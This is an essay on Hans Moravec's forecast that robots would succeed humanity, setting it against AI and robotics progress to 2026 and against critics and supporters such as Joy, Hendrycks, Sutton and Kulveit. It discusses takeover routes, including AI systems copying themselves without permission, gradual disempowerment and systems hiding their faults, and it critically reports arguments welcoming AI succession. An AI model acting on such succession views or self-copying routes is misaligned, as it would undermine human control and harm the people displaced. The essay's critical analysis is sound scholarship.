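AI has advanced very quickly in intellectual work. The evaluation group METR measures how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On its largely software tasks, the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Also in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked every step, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

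Robots are much further behind. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) predicts four generations of them, each lasting about a decade. *The Universal Robot* illustrates these generations with a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. The first generation (2000 to 2010) follows its program and bangs its elbow every time. The second (2010 to 2020) has a choice of actions at each step and a "pain" program that marks down whichever action came before a collision, so it gradually learns to chop with the other hand. The third (2020 to 2030) practises the whole task in a simulation of the kitchen before cooking. The fourth (2030 to 2040) adds reasoning, which gives it most human abilities.

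Robotics companies now use the third generation's method, in the decade Moravec expected. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the California company Figure describes a movement controller for its humanoid robots that it trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. But these robots still struggle with chores that he assigned to the first generation. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports Figure's results from 30 homes that its robots had not trained in. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials, which is too unreliable for household use. Moravec's short-range forecast for homes had failed long before. According to a reader's review of *Mind Children*, he predicted on page 23 that a general-purpose home robot would arrive within ten years.

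Factories are easier, because engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. About five million industrial robots were working in 2025, though most lack the general abilities Moravec had in mind. At BMW's plant in South Carolina that year, Figure's robots placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of operation, or about 72 an hour. In November 2026 the logistics company GXO set a target of deploying up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

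Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) estimates that 16,500 humanoids were shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. HumanoidMegaHub cites a similar estimate of just over 16,000 from the research firm Counterpoint. Counterpoint found that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth, so the shipment figures are a poor measure of how much useful work the robots do.

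In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec said what would prove him wrong about hardware. If some animal or human skill still eluded robots once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain, then brains must have some ability that computers lack. Robots' difficulty with housework is not enough to prove him wrong, because he set no time limit and a robot can also fail because nobody has yet written or trained the right software. Figure's success rate rose from 9% to 56% when it included a large set of data on human behaviour and kept the other training conditions the same, which suggests that robots can learn what they are missing.

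Robots are even further from maintaining, reproducing and improving themselves without help, which would complete the takeover. Machines have made the most progress on improvement, because much of it is software work, and METR finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. Repair and reproduction require physical work. In 1990 Farmer and Belin thought industry was already getting close, since the factories that made Macintosh computers used almost no human labour. They also described a NASA study which concluded that 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon could mine aluminium, make its own spare parts and build copies of itself. Nobody has built a factory that can do this.

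Robots in 2026 depend on people even for ordinary work. BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions for its pilot, and the company 1X, which is selling a $20,000 home robot, offers owners a human expert to supervise it remotely through difficult tasks. People also run the mines, chip plants and power stations that all these machines rely on, and even an AI that can prove theorems could not keep its own data centre running for long without human workers.

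### The expected route and the actual one

Moravec expected intelligence to develop from movement. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), he called mobile robots the most likely route to solving problems such as common sense. He pointed out that octopuses and squid, which move about, have large brains, while their relatives the clams, which stay put, have very little brain. A mobile animal or robot keeps encountering unexpected things. Engineers could therefore add abilities in roughly the order that evolution had, and by 2000 he thought this would need "no great theories or insights". He calculated that the capacity of large computers was growing as much in a decade as that of the largest nervous systems had in a hundred million years.

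Today's leading AI systems took a different route. They learned mainly from text and other records of human culture, and became good at conversation, programming and mathematics without having a body. Attempts to give robots general abilities now build on similar methods.

Moravec did foresee that machines would do mathematics before housework. He noted in 1994 that programs around 1970 could already reason about as well as college freshmen, while robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He explained that our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and people are not very good at it. This contrast is now known as Moravec's paradox. In 1998 he pictured human abilities as a landscape that computing was slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and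 theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He also expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" by the time robots could perceive the world well enough to use them.

Moravec also put social interaction on the peaks, and expected machines to talk intelligently about any subject only when the flood had covered everything. Language models could hold such conversations well before robots could reliably make a bed. His mistake probably comes from his view of common sense. He complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of bicycles or diseases, and he expected robots to acquire such models by simulating the world around them. Much of that knowledge turned out to be available in writing. Moravec told Hanson that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reach full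 intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought. Text is largely a record of that surface, and training on it has worked far better than he expected. He was right, though, that it would take trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge.

He also came close to describing how companies would train such systems. In his 1998 preview of *Robot*, large computers at a factory process large training data sets, and the company copies the results into many cheaper machines. Yet he thought AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, because nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. But the expense makes sense if, as in his own factory example, a company can copy what one expensive computer has learned and sell it to millions of customers.

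Evolution may not fully explain why mathematics came first. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found clear acceleration on measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where a computer can automatically check an answer and reward the model for being right. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Housework is hard to check, and there is also far less recorded data on how to do it. Robotics companies are trying to fill that gap with recordings of people. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure reports that its robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from video filmed from a person's point of view, without any robot data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) names coping with new settings and objects as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity, and broader data should help most with that challenge.

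AI's actual development fits Moravec's larger thesis, that culture would pass from people to machines, better than his own plan does. He wanted robots to retrace the evolution of animals first and take up most of human culture later. Today's models learned from human culture first, and robots are now learning to move by watching people.

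## How readers answered, and the later dispute over AI as humanity's successor

The printed chapter itself drew very little comment. Yaeger gave the talk a paragraph, but almost everyone else who answered Moravec was responding to *Mind Children*. Even Farmer and Belin, who were from the workshop, cited the book as their source for the growth of computing power. Their reference list includes Dawkins's paper from the workshop proceedings but not Moravec's chapter.

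Langton came close to Moravec's thesis in his summary of the workshop for Whole Earth Review in spring 1988. He reported a "sobering realization" that one major stage in the evolution of life on Earth was ending and another beginning. But his reason was that humans could now copy, alter or replace their own genes, and he did not mention Moravec. The magazine later printed a long extract from Steven Levy's *Artificial Life* (1992), a history of the field. The extract follows the biologist Thomas Ray, who found the proceedings inspiring but wanted to make computer programs evolve, and it does not discuss Moravec's talk.

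Moravec's book *Mind Children* drew much more attention than the paper. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), John McCarthy advised Harvard University Press to publish the book and predicted that most readers would, like him, find some of its ideas convincing and others not. The file is dated 31 December 1986, almost nine months before the workshop, so Moravec's talk probably drew on an existing manuscript. By early January 1989, the Washington Post, the New York Times and the New Yorker had all reviewed the book, according to Moravec's list, *Book Reviews of Mind Children*.

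### A reply from within the field

Among artificial life researchers, Farmer and Belin came closest to answering Moravec. They expected that within fifty to a hundred years there would be organisms designed by people but able to reproduce and evolve by themselves. They wrote their essay for the sixtieth birthday of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked what people should be thinking about but were not. Langton and his co-editors printed it in the second volume of workshop proceedings in 1991.

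Farmer and Belin explain more exactly than Moravec why this would speed up evolution. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that a giraffe which stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. He was wrong about bodies, but culture does work this way, because people pass on what they have learned. Artificial organisms would extend the process to hardware. A giraffe that wanted its young to have longer necks could redesign them. People would do the redesigning at first, as they already do when they change a car's blueprints, and later the machines would do it themselves. Farmer and Belin thought this change would matter as much as the arrival of culture. They thought our successors could also be biological, since parents who could safely raise their children's intelligence by genetic engineering would probably do so.

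Gell-Mann had also asked about the dangers of human tribalism, and Farmer and Belin applied the question to the whole species. They wrote that no species has lasted forever and that humans may be the first to create their own successor. Rejecting artificial life without thinking harder about it, they argued, would be "shallow anthropocentrism". This is a fair warning against reflex disgust, but past extinctions are no reason to welcome the next one, just as the fact that everyone dies is no reason to accept murder.

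Farmer and Belin were much more worried than Moravec about weapons. Their example came from *Fiasco*, a novel by Stanisław Lem in which explorers find a planet circled by a ring of weapons that looks like rock. Two rival powers had built missile shields in orbit, and each learned to jam the other's controls, so both gave their satellites more independence. Because launching material was expensive, they also made the satellites able to reproduce, and the weapons then evolved beyond anyone's control. Farmer and Belin wanted treaties to prevent such machines from ever being built. Unlike a nuclear stockpile, the machines could multiply while governments argued about them, so a later change of heart might come too late.

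They thought economic incentives made artificial life unavoidable, and that people could still decide its "form and innate drives", but only at the beginning.

Farmer soon had a chance to practise this. In late 1989 Ray came to Los Alamos with a plan to let self-copying programs evolve in the memory of a personal computer, with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. Langton and Farmer persuaded him to simulate an imaginary computer instead and keep the programs inside it, written in a code that would not run anywhere else. They also warned him not to expect much, since most mutations break a program. On the first run, in January 1990, Ray put in a single program of 80 instructions. Soon a parasite of only 45 instructions evolved, which reproduced by using its neighbours' copying code. Langton and Farmer had badly underestimated how readily such programs would evolve, which made it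 all the more sensible to have contained them from the start.

### Is succession likely?

The physicist Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He conceded that Moravec's forty-year estimate was not absurd if thinking is a kind of computation, but objected that Moravec treated this premise as settled. If the premise is true, he argued, computers will overtake us and be conscious. If the philosopher John Searle is right, a computer could reproduce everything a brain does without any awareness, and we would hand the planet to "insentient robots". Penrose himself believed that the brain does something no computation can reproduce, in which case computers would never really understand anything and people would remain in charge.

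Penrose's own view now looks the weakest of these as a forecast. He argued for it largely from mathematics, where he thought people could see truths that no fixed procedure would reach. AI's recent successes in mathematics do not settle what understanding is, but they make it hard to believe that a lack of insight will keep machines subordinate. They do not bear on Searle's possibility, which concerns what machines experience rather than what they can do.

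Moravec kept up the argument for years, including in *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (1992) and *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), a review of Penrose's next book. In a 1999 letter he discussed Searle's best-known thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules well enough to hold a conversation in it. He thought it showed how far the intuitions of traditional philosophy were from the findings of the new sciences of mind. In *Superhumanism* (1995), Platt's profile for Wired, he held that if a robot seems conscious and claims to be, nobody can prove that it isn't. But he also expected programmers to be able to make a robot behave this way, and a robot's claim to be conscious is poor evidence that it is if someone programmed it to make that claim.

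Jacques Servin raised a more practical doubt in Mediamatic. He expected the study of artificial life to yield software equivalents of self-cleaning ovens within a decade or two, rather than the "domestic golems" that Moravec had predicted.

Later forecasters often used Moravec's hardware figures but not his biological argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge cited *Mind Children* for the steady growth of computing and predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge told Platt that Moravec went beyond the "wildest extremes" of the other technological optimists, and quickly added that he meant this as praise.

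Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, returned to the biological argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution by selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in success, and he argued that AI systems will have all three as companies copy and modify them. Competition would then favour systems that take over human work, gain influence and preserve themselves. This is close to Moravec's race between two heredities, but Hendrycks need not have borrowed from him, because anyone who applies Dawkins's general idea of selection to machines is likely to reach a similar conclusion.

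This argument is weakest on the question of who does the selecting. Levy quotes Ray's distinction between artificial selection, in which a breeder chooses, and natural selection, in which creatures find their own ways to succeed, including by exploiting one another. As long as developers and customers decide which AI systems to copy, selection is mostly artificial and should favour systems that please them. This offers some protection, although a system can also please people by hiding its faults. Hendrycks's case becomes much stronger once AI systems can earn money, buy computing power and copy themselves without permission.

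Moravec's influence is easiest to document in Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", Sutton quoted Moravec's advice that humans should give the machines every advantage and bow out when they have nothing left to contribute. Sutton gave four reasons in a September 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: humanity has no single authority or shared view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most power and resources.

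Sutton's last step is the weakest. The cleverest people seldom run countries, and power among humans depends heavily on law, property and loyalty. A large enough gap in intelligence might override all of these, as it did between humans and other apes, but no one knows how large it would have to be.

### Could people prevent it?

Moravec told Platt that people like himself had about as much influence on progress as "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Yet in the same interview he said that writing the laws for robot companies would be the most important thing humanity ever did. When Platt objected that the arrangement seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said that everything would depend on how people set it up, which would give those people far more influence than his comparison suggests.

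He also said that nobody would have progress forced on them. People would choose to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems to care about them. But buying a cleaning robot does not mean agreeing to a successor to humanity, which would arrive even for people who refused to buy one. The disaster Moravec described to Platt involves no choice by customers. A robot company goes out of business and leaves its automated research division unsupervised in space. The machines there compete, evolve and spread back towards Earth. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that.

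Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took Moravec's forecasts as a reason to stop developing such machines. The most alarming material in his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) comes from Moravec's later book *Robot*. Moravec wrote that when the Isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, mammals from the north wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that robots in a completely free market would do the same to people, by competing for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He expected taxes and regulation to provide "some breathing room".

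Joy accepted that computers would be powerful enough by about 2030. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-copying machines differed from earlier dangers because they could multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. After a career of struggling to make software reliable, he also thought engineers overestimate their ability to design things.

Joy drew on the history of the atomic bomb. The physicists carried on after Germany surrendered, largely because the project had momentum, and the later plan for international control failed. Joy therefore wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work before they reached that point. Moravec had argued in 1978 that any country that stopped would lose to its rivals. That is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but it is also the usual argument for a treaty. Sutton's point about the lack of a world authority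 doesn't rule out a treaty either, since the countries and companies that can build the most advanced AI are few enough to negotiate.

In April 2000, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised a public debate at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Joy and Moravec both took part.

Joy quotes a passage describing a slower way to lose control. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated for humans to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned only when he turned the page that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous but thought this reasoning deserved an answer.

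Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a much fuller version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI fills these roles, that reason to serve people disappears, even if no machine rebels. They compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens. Similarly, once AI systems produce and consume most ideas, ideas could spread through a culture without benefiting people.

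Moravec looked forward to a culture that no longer depended on human biology. Kulveit and colleagues consider the same takeover from the side of the people who would lose by it, and ask what those people would have left to bargain with. Butler reasoned the same way when he expected machines to treat humans well for as long as they needed human help. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues also makes the slow progress of robots less reassuring, because people could lose most of their influence in offices and governments long before a machine can build another machine.

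One reply is that people will own the AI systems and can live on the profits, as in Moravec's plan for a long retirement. Loyal systems could also warn their owners that people were losing control. But ownership has value only while courts and governments enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that these institutions would have less reason to do so. Their argument suggests that a society could try to avoid this outcome by keeping people in roles where institutions depend on them, even where machines are cheaper. Competition makes that expensive, so they, like Hendrycks, think it will take cooperation between rivals.

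### Would it be good?

Moravec answered that the machines will be our children. "The robots will be a continuation of us", he told Platt, and they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation means that of its parents. He added that Earth will sooner or later meet a catastrophe, such as a comet or an incurable disease, that only radically changed beings could survive. He called the alternative "the same old human soap opera" and seemed bored with it.

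The catastrophe argument is a good reason to have descendants who can live elsewhere, but it does not show that they should replace everyone else. The comparison with children does not justify replacement either, because children do not usually leave their parents unable to afford food. Joy rejected the comparison because he thought a robot's existence would be so unlike a human one that robots "would in no sense be our children". Farmer and Belin found a sadder comparison in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which a generation of children becomes telepathic and grows so far beyond its parents that they become strangers to each other. The parents are proud of their children and grieve that they cannot follow them.

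Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and explained why in a conversation with Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. He expected the robots Moravec predicted only in the distant future, if ever, and thought that debating whether they were possible just encouraged people to build them. He was worried about the present, arguing that if people come to believe a human being is nothing more than an information-processing machine, they will start to find the end of humanity bearable. Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany as a Jewish boy, and he recalled how describing Jews as vermin had helped to make mass murder acceptable. He accepted comparing the brain to a computer for scientific purposes, but objected to the claim that a human being is nothing more than a machine.

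The analogy is unfair to Moravec, who did not single out any group as victims and wanted a comfortable life for everyone. But Weizenbaum was right that the idea can distort a person's judgement. Moravec assured Platt that the takeover would be "swift and painless", and that the machines would probably recreate humanity in simulations out of historical interest. Penrose had already dismissed an earlier version of this reassurance, in which computers reconstruct the dead by working backwards from the present, because nobody could ever measure the present accurately enough.

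Langton had written that life is a property of how matter is organised, so it could be moved from molecules into a computer. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles challenged this underlying assumption in *Narratives of Artificial Life*. She objected that the definition guarantees the result, since any program with the right organisation then counts as alive. Ray's system displayed a set of bars showing how many programs there were of each length, but the ancestors, parasites and struggles for survival came from the people interpreting it.

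Hayles thought Moravec similarly treated consciousness as the essence of a person and expected a machine to preserve it. She contrasted him with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who considered getting around in the world basic and consciousness a late "cheap trick". The contrast is too sharp, since Moravec also thought intelligence grew out of movement. Hayles is more convincing on the role of clay in his argument. Because clay contains silicon, the story presents the contest between computers and DNA as a "rematch" of an old one, which makes a new and strange event sound familiar.

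Her criticism barely weakens the forecast, since machines could displace people whether or not information is the essence of life. It matters much more to the claim that the machines would be a continuation of us, because they could inherit every library and still lack whatever made the people who wrote the books worth caring about.

Today's advocates of succession mostly still describe AI as humanity's offspring, as Moravec did. Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AI as their offspring and be proud of it, or to be horrified. He regards the change from things that replicate to things that are designed as one of the great transitions in the universe, much as Farmer and Belin did. Farmer and Belin's charge of anthropocentrism has also lasted. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Google co-founder Larry Page accusing Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for worrying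 about humans in particular.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit argues that such views appeal to people because they are comforting. People who work on AI, or just watch it advance, find it painful to think that it might end in disaster. Ideas that present the disaster as noble or inevitable ease that pain, so they spread. This argument applies Moravec's own theory of culture to his conclusion. It would explain why succession is popular even if succession were a bad idea, but it doesn't show that succession is a bad idea, since true beliefs can be comforting too.

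The stronger objection is that winning an evolutionary contest doesn't make something valuable. Joy quotes the nanotechnology advocate Eric Drexler on "gray goo", an imagined swarm of tiny self-copying machines that eats every living thing. Drexler wrote that such machines might be superior to us in evolutionary terms, but "this need not make them valuable". Moravec would have agreed about the goo, but he believed that his robots would be different because they would learn their goals and values from people. His case for welcoming them therefore depends on those values surviving many rounds of redesign under competition, and on the machines being able to enjoy the result. Neither follows from the genetic takeover, which would be just as complete if the machines felt nothing.
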